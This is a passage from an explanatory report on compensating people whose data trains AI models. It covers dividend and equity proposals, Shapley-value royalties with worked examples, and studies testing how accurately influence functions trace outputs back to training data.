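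These demographic gaps don't transfer directly to chatbots. Each example in the three datasets described a person, so the score depended partly on facts that person could not change. A language model learns mostly from what people write. But the problem of prolific contributors probably transfers, because a small minority writes much of the content on many websites. The scores were also unreliable for the study's one neural network. Their average correlation with the effect of removing an example and continuing training was 0.24, compared with 0.93 for the simplest type of model.

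### Why Vincent advises against individual cheques

Vincent still recommends against calculating personal payments for past data, and would spend the money on public goods or in similarly broad ways until valuation methods improve. In later experiments that supported this advice, Vincent and Hecht varied the definition of data value and found that seemingly minor choices could greatly change how the money was divided. An official would have to choose a definition, and contributors who received less as a result could reasonably ask for a justification.

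They found that valuing the data of whole groups worked better. It requires fewer calculations, usually leads to more equal payments, and lets each group's members decide how to divide their share. For example, a fan-fiction community could pay its moderators even if no formula gave them credit.

Individual payments can also change what people do. Raghavan and Schneier chose equal shares partly because paying by the word would encourage people to post drivel, or to generate it with AI. The California working group feared that a market in personal data would push poor people into selling their privacy. Vincent thinks individual prices can still make sense in markets for new data, where people can bargain before they hand it over.

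### Taking money from the companies

A government that owns part of an AI company has to regulate its own investment. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help it grow. The same government might have to decide whether to stop the company releasing a dangerous model. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman argues in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI may want this arrangement partly as insurance against regulation.

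Sanders's bill has some protection against this. An independent commission of seven people, no more than four of them from one party, would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. Those representatives could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit, and commissioners could not own AI shares themselves. But the president would nominate the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, whose voters would also be expecting their payments.

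The public might become more forgiving too. At a RadicalxChange discussion, some participants worried that people paid to own AI would stop objecting to how companies use it. Hardly anyone would stop objecting for $2.94 a year, but $1,029 each is more than $4,000 for a family of four, and that family might hesitate to vote to pause a profitable model. However, owners also have a reason to watch a company closely, and RadicalxChange expects a stake to give people a reason to shape AI as well as support it. There is little evidence yet for either view.

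### Dividends and the four conditions of consent

People would receive a dividend whether or not they approved of AI. A poet who wanted her work kept out of training could tear up the cheque, but the training would continue. The dividend would not tell her what companies did with her poems or let her withdraw them later, and the same payment would cover every use. Sanders's bill states that AI companies took people's work "without permission, acknowledgment, or compensation", but it would not require them to ask permission in future.

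Raghavan and Schneier's plan would move further from consent, because companies that paid the fee would receive a licence to train on public data. Only people whose private data went into an exempt product would have a real choice, since the exemption requires their explicit permission.

Vincent's tax gives companies a reason to ask permission, because licensing data reduces their tax bill. Whether contributors benefit depends on whose permission counts. If a licence from Reddit earned the same reduction as one from a group that Reddit's users had chosen to join, companies would probably buy from Reddit, and the users would again have no say.

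Contributor equity could come closest to consent if people joined a bargaining group voluntarily, knew what they were agreeing to, and could turn down particular uses. Leaving the group would be harder to arrange. A novelist who changed her mind could keep her books out of the next model, but she would still own shares in one already trained on them.

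## How does the Shapley value divide money among contributors?

Paying people by merit, in cash or in shares, requires a way to measure how much each person's data contributed. Token counts and leave-one-out effects are both poor measures. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains when several people cooperate, and many computer scientists now use it to divide a model's value among the people who supplied its training data.

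### Three writers, six orders

Suppose that a developer can train a model on the work of three writers. A and B have each explained how to fix the same boiler, so either text will do. C has written about something else. Let v be the money a model earns when the developer trains it on a given group's work:

- A alone, B alone, or A and B together: $60
- C alone: $30
- C together with A, B or both: $100

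A writer's Shapley value is the amount she adds when she joins the group, averaged over every possible order in which the writers could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| A, C, B | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| B, A, C | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| B, C, A | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| C, A, B | $70 | $0 | $30 |
| C, B, A | $0 | $70 | $30 |
| Average | $31.67 | $31.67 | $36.67 |

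As a formula, the share of contributor i among n contributors is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of people in the group. The second bracket is the amount i adds by joining S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For A, the formula gives:

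- joining first: 1/3 × $60 = $20
- joining after C only: 1/6 × $70 = $11.67
- joining after B, with or without C: $0

Leave-one-out divides the money very differently. Removing A costs the developer nothing, because B's text does the same job, and removing B costs nothing because A's text does. Removing C costs $40. So C gets $40, A and B get nothing, and the developer keeps the remaining $60, even though it needed either A's or B's text to earn it. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, give this treatment of duplicates as a main reason for preferring the Shapley value, since near-duplicates are common in training data.

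### Why researchers call it fair

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole value, which is $100 in the example.
- *Symmetry*: two contributors who would add the same amount to any group get the same share, as A and B do.
- *Null player*: somebody who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- *Linearity*: if the developer sells two products, a contributor's share of the total is the sum of her shares of each.

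Leave-one-out breaks the efficiency axiom. Payment by token breaks the null player axiom, because even gibberish earns money.

The axioms do not determine what people deserve. In Parfit's example of the miners, five people take part in a rescue that needs only four. If they arrive one at a time in random order, the fourth makes the difference, and each is equally likely to be fourth. The Shapley value therefore credits each of them with a fifth of the rescue, a division Parfit rejects. Leave-one-out credits nobody, because removing any one of them would still leave enough rescuers.

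### When thousands of people say much the same thing

If B had never written anything, A would get $65 and C would get $35. B's arrival cuts A's share by more than half, although her text is as good as it was before. Now suppose that 1,000 people have written interchangeable boiler advice. C arrives first in one order out of 1,001 and adds $30, and in all the others she adds $40:

- C: ≈ $39.99
- the 1,000 boiler writers together: ≈ $60.01
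- each boiler writer: ≈ 6 cents

Most forum users are like the boiler writers. Unlike leave-one-out, the Shapley value pays them as a group, but it splits the money among everyone who said the same thing. A person with an unusual story gets much more, as long as the story makes the model more valuable.

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, worked out a general version of this. When the number of contributors, I, is large, one contributor's Shapley value is approximately:

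(size of her dataset ÷ average size) × signal × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(I − 1)) ÷ I

The signal measures how a contributor's data differs from everyone else's in ways that change v. The rest of the formula shrinks as people join, from about 0.0075 with 1,000 contributors to about 0.000014 with a million, so the same dataset is worth about 520 times less in the larger group. Someone whose data is typical has a signal near zero and can expect at most a payment on the scale of an equal split. The result assumes that v depends on the mix of data and changes smoothly with it, which may be only roughly true of a large language model.

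If everyone's text were equally useful, symmetry and efficiency would require equal shares. In the earlier example, where a model's value grows as N^0.1, each person would get V(N) ÷ N, ten times the leave-one-out payment. This answers Zuckerberg's argument, because the small contributions now add up to the full value of the model. But the novelist with a million tokens would again get $67.

### A model for every group

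To calculate the shares exactly, a developer has to know v for every possible group of contributors, which means training a separate model for each group. Three writers require seven models, and n contributors require 2ⁿ − 1, which is 1,023 for ten contributors and more than a billion for thirty. GPT2-small, a tiny model by current standards, takes about four days to train on one Nvidia A100 chip, so valuing ten contributors exactly would take that chip about 11 years.

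Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2019, reduces the computation by sampling. According to *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the software adds the training data piece by piece in a random order and records how much the model improves each time. It repeats this with other orders and averages the results. Pieces added late usually improve the model very little, so the software ends each pass once the gains become negligible and counts the remaining gains as zero.

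A small sample of orders can be very unfair to individuals. If the software drew the orders A-B-C, C-A-B and B-C-A, A would get $43.33 and B would get $20, even though their work is interchangeable. Sampling more orders would close the gap, but each one takes more training. Training also involves chance, so the scores can change when the developer repeats the calculation.

Sun and colleagues reduce the computation in another way, by sorting contributors into groups. With 100 contributors in ten groups of ten, the calculation for one person treats members of that person's group as individual players and each of the other nine groups as a single player. This gives 19 players and about 524,000 combinations, compared with more than 10³⁰ for 100 separate players. They also train a second model to predict the Shapley values for each new output, and have tested the method on image classifiers.

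*Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to value the ranked answers used in post-training with fewer models. Nine sources of rankings would normally require training 511 models. The researchers proved that, if training worked perfectly, each source would shift the model's preferences by the same amount whichever sources came before it. A developer could then train nine models, one for each source, and add up the shifts. In practice, the sums differed from the results of models trained on several sources by no more than twice the usual difference between two training runs on identical data.

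### Scoring data during a single training run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, score training texts without retraining the model. Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, each based on a batch of texts. The researchers choose a test text in advance and check, at each step, whether a training text pushes the parameters in a direction that improves predictions of the test text. The training text gets credit if it does and a negative score if it pushes the other way.

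This credit is close to the Shapley value for one small training step. The linearity axiom lets the researchers add up the credits over the whole run. The simplest version takes barely longer than ordinary training. Another version takes about twice as long and also divides credit between similar texts in the same batch.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues tested whether a text gets credit for outputs that don't copy it. They took a Wikipedia article about a band from the training data of a GPT2-small model and had GPT-4 write new texts that resembled the article to varying degrees. They then ranked all roughly 320,000 training texts by their contribution to each new text.

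| New text | Article's average rank by one-run Shapley value | Article's average rank by word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Light paraphrase | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 1.6 |
| Same general topic only | 142 to 146 | 20,917 |

The text that shared only a topic with the article was a story about a classical violinist who takes up jazz. The two had almost no wording in common, yet the article still ranked in the top 0.05 per cent. Wang, Mittal and colleagues conclude that some owners should get royalties even when an output looks nothing like their work.

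The experiment is good evidence that a text can matter without being copied, at least in a small model. It is weaker evidence for royalties, because a rank doesn't show how much money a text's contribution is worth. An article in 142nd place may have earned a fraction of a cent if thousands of texts share the credit. Copyright also doesn't cover topics, so the article's writers would need some other ground for payment, such as their labour.

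Two other findings matter for diffuse contributors. When the test text was about mathematics, general web pages helped during the first few steps, while the model was learning basic language, but their credit soon turned negative and then settled near zero. Scientific papers received most of the credit. About 16 per cent of the training texts had negative scores overall. A model trained without them reached the same accuracy in about a quarter fewer steps, so it is likely that many of those texts were poor material.

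The method has limits as a basis for pay. Developers have to choose the test texts before training starts, although saved copies of the half-trained model may allow a later estimate. The method also scores each text along the path of one training run, and it can't show what the model would have been like without that text.

### A royalty for each output

Jiachen T. Wang, the lead author of the one-run study, had already proposed a way of turning Shapley values into royalties, with Zhun Deng, Hiroaki Chiba-Okabe, Boaz Barak and Weijie Su. Their *Shapley royalty share* works as follows:

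1. A user pays for an output, such as a picture.
2. The developer trains a version of the model on each combination of owners' works, and one on public-domain material only.
3. For each version, the developer calculates how likely it would have been to produce the same picture. The v of a combination is the logarithm of how many times likelier the picture is than under the public-domain version.
4. The developer calculates each owner's Shapley value and changes any negative value to zero.
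5. Each owner's share is her value divided by the total, and she gets that share of whatever part of the payment the developer sets aside for owners.

Suppose that the picture is 8 times likelier with painter X's work, twice as likely with painter Y's, and 32 times likelier with both. In powers of two, those are gains of 3, 1 and 5. If the user pays $1 and the developer sets aside 20 per cent for owners:

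- X: (3 + 4) ÷ 2 = 3.5, or 70 per cent of the owners' money = 14 cents
- Y: (1 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.5, or 30 per cent of the owners' money = 6 cents

Wang, Deng and colleagues tested this with pictures by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, with four companies' logos, and with collections of text. To save money, they trained one base model and fine-tuned it on each combination of owners' data. The owner whose work most resembled the output got the largest share, and when a picture mixed several painters' styles, each of those painters got a share.

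They also asked for logos in the style of Coca-Cola and DHL, which were not among the four companies. The shares came out nearly equal. They regard this as a good result because no company gets an undue reward. But the shares always add up to 100 per cent, so the four companies would divide the full royalty for a logo that none of them had influenced. Their method also replaces negative values with zero, the same clipping rule that made some of Vincent and colleagues' simulated dividends so unequal.

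The scheme suits a few large data owners. Wang, Deng and colleagues say that the shares of very small sources would be minimal and possibly just noise, which rules out most people who each contribute only a little data. For a busy product, they suggest calculating the shares for a small sample of outputs and using the averages to divide the day's revenue.

The developer normally decides how much to set aside for the owners. As an alternative, Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest treating the developer as another player, without whom no group earns anything. For the three writers, this gives:

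- developer: $59.17
- C: $19.17
- A and B: $10.83 each

With very many contributors and a value that grows as N^0.1, the developer's share is about 91 per cent (1 ÷ 1.1). The contributors would divide the other 9 per cent, slightly less than the tenth they would get from leave-one-out. This result assumes that the developer is irreplaceable. If several companies could train an equally good model on the same data, the contributors could reasonably claim more.

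### Paying for works the model looks up

Calculating the Shapley value takes much less computing when a model answers from web pages it has just looked up. The pages are in its context window, the text the model can read while it writes its answer, so a company can remove one and ask the question again without retraining the model.

Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, propose a rule for this setting that differs from the Shapley value. They start from the *core*, the set of divisions in which every group gets at least as much as it could have earned by itself. In the example of the three writers the core is empty. A could earn $60 alone and so could B, and there is only $100 to share. The *least core* is the division that makes the largest shortfall of any group as small as possible. It gives:

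- A and B: $30 each
- C: $40
- largest shortfall: $30, for example for A and C, who get $70 but could have earned $100

The Shapley value leaves A and C short by $31.67, so the difference is small here. Harris and colleagues prefer the least core because it puts creators' incentives first, and a badly underpaid group has a reason to leave. The least core does not help people who say the same thing as everyone else. With 1,000 interchangeable boiler writers, it also pays each about 6 cents.

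Harris and colleagues tested the idea on questions that came with 10 or 32 documents each. For each group of documents they looked at, one call to an AI model answered the question from those documents alone, and a second call graded the answer. With 32 documents there are more than four billion groups, too many to test them all. An earlier sampling method was allowed 8,192 calls per question, and one of Harris and colleagues' methods did equally well with about 2,200.

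The fastest versions, which asked an AI model to guess which groups were underpaid, often needed fewer than 150 calls. They rarely gave credit to irrelevant documents, but in some settings they gave no credit to as many as 47 per cent of the documents that could have answered the question alone. The sampling method missed under 4 per cent of those documents but gave some credit to 72 per cent of the irrelevant ones, so a company's choice of method would affect whom it underpaid.

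The grader's errors can change payments substantially. Suppose only one of two pages contains the answer, so the least core gives that page the whole payment. If the model answers from its own general knowledge while reading the other page, the grader will record both pages as sufficient, and each will get half.

Parallel, a company that sells web tools for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for users), now uses Shapley values for similar payments. It launched a platform called Index on 19 May (Parallel, 2026). When an agent uses a source, Index estimates that source's Shapley value, and pays more for content that is unusual, hard to replace, or part of valuable work. The first partners included *The Atlantic*, the data provider PitchBook and several independent newsletters. *Fortune*, also a partner, reports that Parallel shares advertising revenue with publications whose content the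 agents use.

Parallel has not said how much it expects to pay. But before a site joins, anyone can enter its web address and see which queries it is helping to answer, how often agents refer to it, and how unusual its contribution is. This lets owners make a better-informed decision than most training deals allow, though it also means that Parallel's agents already read sites that have not joined. The information and the money go to the site owner, so a forum user would have to hope that her platform passed them on.

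### Who chooses v

Every payment in these schemes depends on v, which someone has to choose. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, show how much a seemingly technical choice can matter. A single forum post isn't enough to train a useful model, so the developer has to decide what v should be for very small groups. One widely available software package ignores groups of fewer than five examples by default.

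Suppose that the developer in the three-writer example decides that one writer's work is too little to train on, and sets v to zero for each writer alone. Larger groups earn the same as before, and so does the finished model. The Shapley values become:

- A and B: $26.67 each, down from $31.67
- C: $46.67, up from $36.67

Diehl and Wilson varied this choice in a dataset of credit records. The median person's payment could change by about five times the average payment, and some people's by about fifteen times. They also varied how they scored a model's errors, and many payments changed even when the new measure ranked every model in the same order. A dishonest payer could search the defensible versions of v for one that favours its friends, and an honest payer would have no clear reason to pick one over another. Diehl and Wilson conclude that the axioms matter in practice only when the people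 concerned agree on v.

The choice of how to measure value does not always matter much. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues valued their nine sources with three reward models, which are AI models that grade answers, and got broadly consistent results. But all three were general-purpose graders, so their agreement is little evidence of what would happen if one payer wanted accurate answers and another wanted customers to spend more time on its app.

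A payer's v measures what the payer wants. Suppose a nurse has spent years explaining on a forum how to care for people with dementia at home. An insurer trains a model on her posts to help it reject claims for home care, and sets v to the money the model saves. If her posts make the model better at finding grounds for rejection, her Shapley value goes up. She may find this use of her work repugnant, but her objection doesn't enter the formula, which measures only how much her posts add to the insurer's savings.

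The nurse could refuse to take part if the scheme let her. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) models contributors who each decide whether to join a platform, given the pay and a private cost that the platform can't see. A moral objection could count as a very high cost, so the nurse would stay out. But refusal is her only way to influence the result, because the platform still chooses v. In the model, dividing a fixed budget by Shapley value can leave no stable outcome, because somebody always wants to join or leave. Paying people in proportion to their marginal contributions, as leave-one-out does, always allows a stable outcome, but it pays interchangeable contributors nothing while they all remain.

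Wang, Deng and colleagues design their royalty as a contract, so an owner who signs it may well have consented. Any consent would come from the contract, since a developer could apply the same formula to people it had never asked. The researchers leave open what to do about owners who are unwilling to sign, or about large numbers of people with small datasets.

Contributors would have more influence if they helped choose v. The nurse's forum could vote to count only the uses its members approve of, and Shapley's axioms would hold for that v as well as for the insurer's. But the nurse would earn nothing from the uses they rejected, and the insurer could keep using her posts unless a contract or a law prevented it.

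To calculate her share exactly, the insurer would have to train a model on everybody's data except hers. She would have asked for that model, but the insurer would use it only to work out how much to pay her.

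## How do influence functions trace an output to training data, and how accurate are they?

If the nurse accused the insurer's model of using her posts, she could mean that its output resembles something she wrote, that the output would have been different if the insurer had left her posts out of the training data, or simply that her posts were in the training data. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) separates these meanings because they call for different evidence and would probably benefit different people.

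Resemblance is the easiest to show, since software has long been able to compare texts. But it doesn't show that the model relied on a particular person's posts. If she and a hospital leaflet both recommend night lights for people who wander, the model could have learned the advice from the leaflet. Most comparison software also measures overall similarity, which wouldn't help a novelist who thinks a chatbot has copied her plot.

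It is harder to show that the output would have been different without her posts, because that requires working out what a model trained without them would have produced. Influence functions estimate this leave-one-out effect without retraining the model. The texts with the most influence on an output may look unrelated to it, so the nurse might not be able to check the result by reading them.

The easiest question to answer is whether a writer's posts were in the training data, as long as the developer keeps records and publishes them. If it doesn't, she can give the model the first half of a post and see whether it produces the rest. But then she has to find the evidence herself, and the model may have learned the passage from another page that quoted her.

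A royalty for each output depends on resemblance or influence, but permission depends only on what goes into the data. The insurer has to collect the nurse's posts before it can train on them, so it could ask her then, even if it couldn't trace outputs later. Wührl and colleagues would let contributors, users and companies negotiate which meaning of use applies in each case, since a novelist may want money and a researcher may want only a citation.

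### A model with one number

Influence functions are easiest to follow on the smallest possible model, a single number. Suppose that the training data are 2, 4 and 9, and that the model has to guess all three with the same number, θ. Its *loss* on an example z, the penalty for a bad guess, is half the squared distance between them:

L(z) = ½ × (θ − z)²

Training finds the θ with the lowest average loss, which is the mean, 5. If the developer removes the 9 and trains again, θ becomes 3, the mean of 2 and 4, so the leave-one-out effect of the 9 is −2.

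An influence function estimates that effect from the trained model alone:

- gradient, the slope of the loss on 9 when θ is 5: 5 − 9 = −4
- Hessian, the rate at which the slope of the average loss changes as θ moves: 1
- estimated change in θ: (1/3) × (−4) ÷ 1 ≈ −1.33

The estimate is too small because the formula calculates how fast the result changes when the 9 is given very slightly less weight, then assumes that rate stays the same until the 9 has no weight. The change speeds up as the weight falls, because the 2 and the 4 make up more of what is left.

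More data brings the estimate closer to the truth. This table keeps the mean at 5 and removes a single 9:

| Training examples | Actual change in θ | Estimated change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | −1.33 |
| 30 | −0.1379 | −0.1333 |
| 3,000 | −0.0013338 | −0.0013333 |
| 3,000,000 | −0.0000013333 | −0.0000013333 |

Both columns also shrink towards zero, so with a training set the size of the web, the formula could very accurately estimate an effect that is close to zero.

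A developer usually wants to know about an output, not a parameter. Suppose that the output in question is an 8. The original model's loss on it is 4.5, and the slope of that loss is 5 − 8 = −3. Multiplying this slope by each example's gradient and dividing by 3, the number of examples, gives the estimated change in loss:

| Example removed | Its gradient | Estimated change in loss on 8 | Actual change |
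|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | −3 | −3.375 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1.375 |
| 9 | −4 | +4 | +8 |

Without the 9, the model would predict the 8 much worse, so the 9 supported that output. The 2 and the 4 made that output less likely.

The three estimates add up to zero, as they always do when training has reached the lowest point of the average loss, because the slopes there cancel out. Unlike Shapley values, influence scores don't provide a total to divide, so a company would need another rule, such as those Vincent and colleagues tried, to turn them into payments.

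### From one number to billions

For a model with many parameters, the estimated change in the loss on an output z′ when the developer removes a training text z is:

(1/n) × ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training texts, and ∇L(z) is the gradient, now a list with one slope for every parameter. H is the Hessian, a square table of how each slope of the average loss changes as each parameter moves. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, replaces the division in the one-number model. The ᵀ means multiplying matching entries in two lists and adding the results.

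Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, describe the Hessian as the resistance of the other training data. Suppose that a model has just two parameters, one for common spellings and one for the names of Welsh villages. (Real parameters don't have such tidy jobs.) Almost every text depends on the spelling parameter, so its resistance is 10, while the resistance of the village parameter is 0.5. A spelling guide pushes its parameter with a gradient of 3, and so does a village history. If an output depends equally on both parameters, with a slope of 1 for each, their scores before dividing by n are:

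- spelling guide: 1 × 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3
- village history: 1 × 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6

Without the Hessian, both would score 3. The village history gets more credit because few other texts would have held that parameter in place.

The full calculation is impossible for a language model. Even a model with 356 million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with about 127 million billion entries. Storing the gradients is also a problem. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the gradients for 10,000 texts and a model with 7 billion parameters would take up about 140 terabytes. At that rate, a web corpus of 365 million texts would need about 5 million terabytes.

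Researchers therefore compress each gradient into a much shorter list, using random numbers in a way that roughly preserves how similar two gradients are. Ran and colleagues save more space by using only the model's output layer, where they found that gradients were largest, and this let them score texts for a model with 32 billion parameters. Researchers also replace the Hessian with something simpler. Three common methods do this differently:

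| Method | What it uses instead of the full Hessian |
|---|---|
| GradSim | Nothing. It compares the two gradients directly, as if every direction had the same resistance. |
| TrackStar | A record of the directions in which gradients often point, so that it can play down common ones, such as those produced by the wording of a standard question. |
| K-FAC | A separate block for each layer of the model, built from two much smaller tables. One describes the signals entering the layer, and the other describes the error signals coming back through it. |

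GradSim takes the least compute, because the other two methods need an extra pass through the training data before they can score anything. In theory, K-FAC comes closest to the true Hessian.

Many current versions also scale every gradient to the same length, so that a few texts with unusually large gradients don't dominate the results. The score then measures how closely two gradients point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. It no longer estimates how much the loss would change, so a text that scores 0.4 has not necessarily contributed twice as much as one that scores 0.2. This is a serious problem for dividing royalties by score, though it matters little to a researcher who only wants to find the top ten texts.

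### Results up to 2024

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a simple model that recognised handwritten digits, using 55,000 training images. They took the 500 images with the largest influence scores for one test digit and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in the model's error on that digit matched closely. That model met the formula's assumptions, but language models don't.

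*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) used a refined form of K-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In larger models, the most influential training texts were related to the output more by theme than by shared wording. But a text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the output. A page that gives a composer's name and then the title of her opera might therefore get almost no credit when a chatbot gives the title first.

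Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced the tracing method TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* and applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and its whole pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens. For thousands of facts, they asked which texts stated the fact and which texts affected the model's answer. To measure the effect, they trained the model for one more step on each highly ranked text and recorded how much more likely the correct answer became.

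TrackStar was best at finding texts that affected the answer, but BM25, a decades-old keyword search that gives more weight to rarer words, was better at finding texts that stated the fact. Many influential texts never mentioned the fact, and seemed to help by making certain names or kinds of answer more likely. The two kinds of text overlapped more as models grew.

Chang and colleagues also showed that small tests can overstate a method's accuracy. An earlier method, TRAK, scored 0.401 when picking the right sentences from about 300 candidates, but 0.001 when picking from 19.6 million. A score of 1 means a correct sentence always came first.

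The most pessimistic study of the period, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings it tested. Li and colleagues attributed this to errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty over whether fine-tuning had converged. Their most basic objection was that a change in a model's parameters doesn't always correspond to a change in its behaviour.

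### Removing the evidence and training again

Three studies from 2026 checked influence scores against data whose effects the researchers could control. In the most direct, *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) chose something a model could learn, such as a fact, and searched the training data for the sentences that could teach it. Then they trained one model on all the data and another without those sentences. If only the first model gave the right answer, it had presumably learned that answer from the removed sentences, so a good influence method should rank them near the top.

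They trained on samples of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, and on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The grammar test required the models to rate a correct sentence as likelier than an incorrect one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table shows the results for the largest sample. Its last three columns give the share of each method's ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the relevant pattern.

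| Pattern | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, pattern removed | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("the boy hurt himself", not "herself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

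K-FAC did best of the influence methods on all four patterns, but for reflexives, about seven of its top ten sentences contained no reflexive. Many of those sentences were still relevant, since one like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself". Keyword search found reflexives perfectly because there are only a few to look for. It tied with the best influence method on "which" questions and did worse on the other two patterns.

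These figures show the methods under favourable conditions. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by how much more they supported the correct version of a test sentence than the incorrect one, but an ordinary paragraph from a chatbot has no incorrect version to compare it with. When they scored the correct version alone, the results were much worse for reflexives and words such as "anymore". The percentages for "anymore" are also based on only 33 test sentences, because the researchers counted only cases that the full model got right and the other model got wrong.

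Facts were harder to isolate in the training data. For 3,221 of the facts in the test, at least ten training sentences mentioned both names involved, such as Warsaw and Poland, so the Wikipedia model had a fair chance of learning them. It learned 659. The researchers then deleted every sentence that mentioned both names in any of those facts, and most sentences that mentioned only one, unless the name was very common. A model trained without these sentences still got 398 of the 659 right.

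This may be because the search missed some ways of writing a name, or because the model guessed from related facts. The model also correctly answered 158 questions that the full model had got wrong, perhaps because its training data no longer included some of the wrong answers. For example, deleting mentions of Warsaw could make a model less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic, and so more likely to answer Prague.

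That left 261 facts the researchers could trace to the deleted sentences. The best method's top ten contained both names at most 26 per cent of the time. On the openly licensed data, the figure was at most 35 per cent, but only 52 facts qualified. With K-FAC, 66 per cent of the top sentences on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers think these scored highly because scaling every gradient to the same length gives extra weight to a single name in a very short text.

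If a company divided a royalty for the answer "Paris is in France" among the top ten sentences, much of the money could go to pages that mention Paris but not France. Those pages may well have helped, since the model needs to have seen the word. But the historian who wrote the sentence stating the fact would find the payments hard to understand. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in influence functions could lead to unfair compensation and to blaming people for outputs they had little to do with.

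### Removing the sentences that scored highest

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to pick out training sentences, then removed them and measured how much this hurt the models' performance. They trained five models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested them on 15 points of grammar. For each point, they set aside sentences that contained the construction itself and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the data.

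They then trained 270 models with different groups of sentences missing. For every point of grammar and in all five models, removing the influential sentences hurt accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that mattered for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

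This is good evidence that influence functions can find text that matters, including text that a keyword search would miss. Removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test did less damage than removing the 60,000 that influence functions ranked highest. So did removing 60,000 sentences that contained the construction being tested, for the five constructions with that many examples. Direct examples made up less than 19 per cent of the 60,000 top-ranked sentences for 14 of the 15 points of grammar, and 34 per cent for the other.

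The study is much weaker evidence for individual payments. The researchers removed 60,000 sentences at once, so a loss of 12 points averages 0.0002 points per sentence. They also point out that the experiment doesn't show whether the scores predict the size of an effect. The largest losses were mostly on grammar that the models had barely learned. Checking the scores took about 5,700 hours of computing on graphics chips, for models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

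### When many texts say the same thing

Most diffuse contributors have written things that other people have written too. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how this overlap affects attribution scores. They invented facts that no model could already know, such as functions that always return a particular value and rules for sending broken-down vehicles to one queue or another. They wrote training documents about these facts, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on them, and measured how well each method found the documents behind an answer.

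With one document for each invented function, TRAK found the right document about 90 per cent of the time. With 50 paraphrased documents for each function, it found less than 10 per cent of them. EK-FAC, the refined form of K-FAC that Grosse and colleagues used, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Adding documents that were worded like the question but described something irrelevant reduced TRAK's score almost to zero. Most of the other gradient-based methods did badly throughout. Keyword search continued to do well, though the invented names made the right documents easy to match.

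Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to two common choices in the calculation. Most methods average the score over every token in a document, although only a few tokens may contain the fact. They also use the same loss that developers use in training, which gives very little weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives a token a 99 per cent chance, the token's gradient is a hundredth of what it would be with log-odds, another common measure. So the better a model has learned the nurse's advice, the less credit the usual formula gives to the words it learned from.

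Switching to log-odds and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens helped a great deal. In one test, the simplest method went from finding 1 per cent of the right documents to all of them. Averaged over all the tests, six methods gained between 35 and 72 percentage points.

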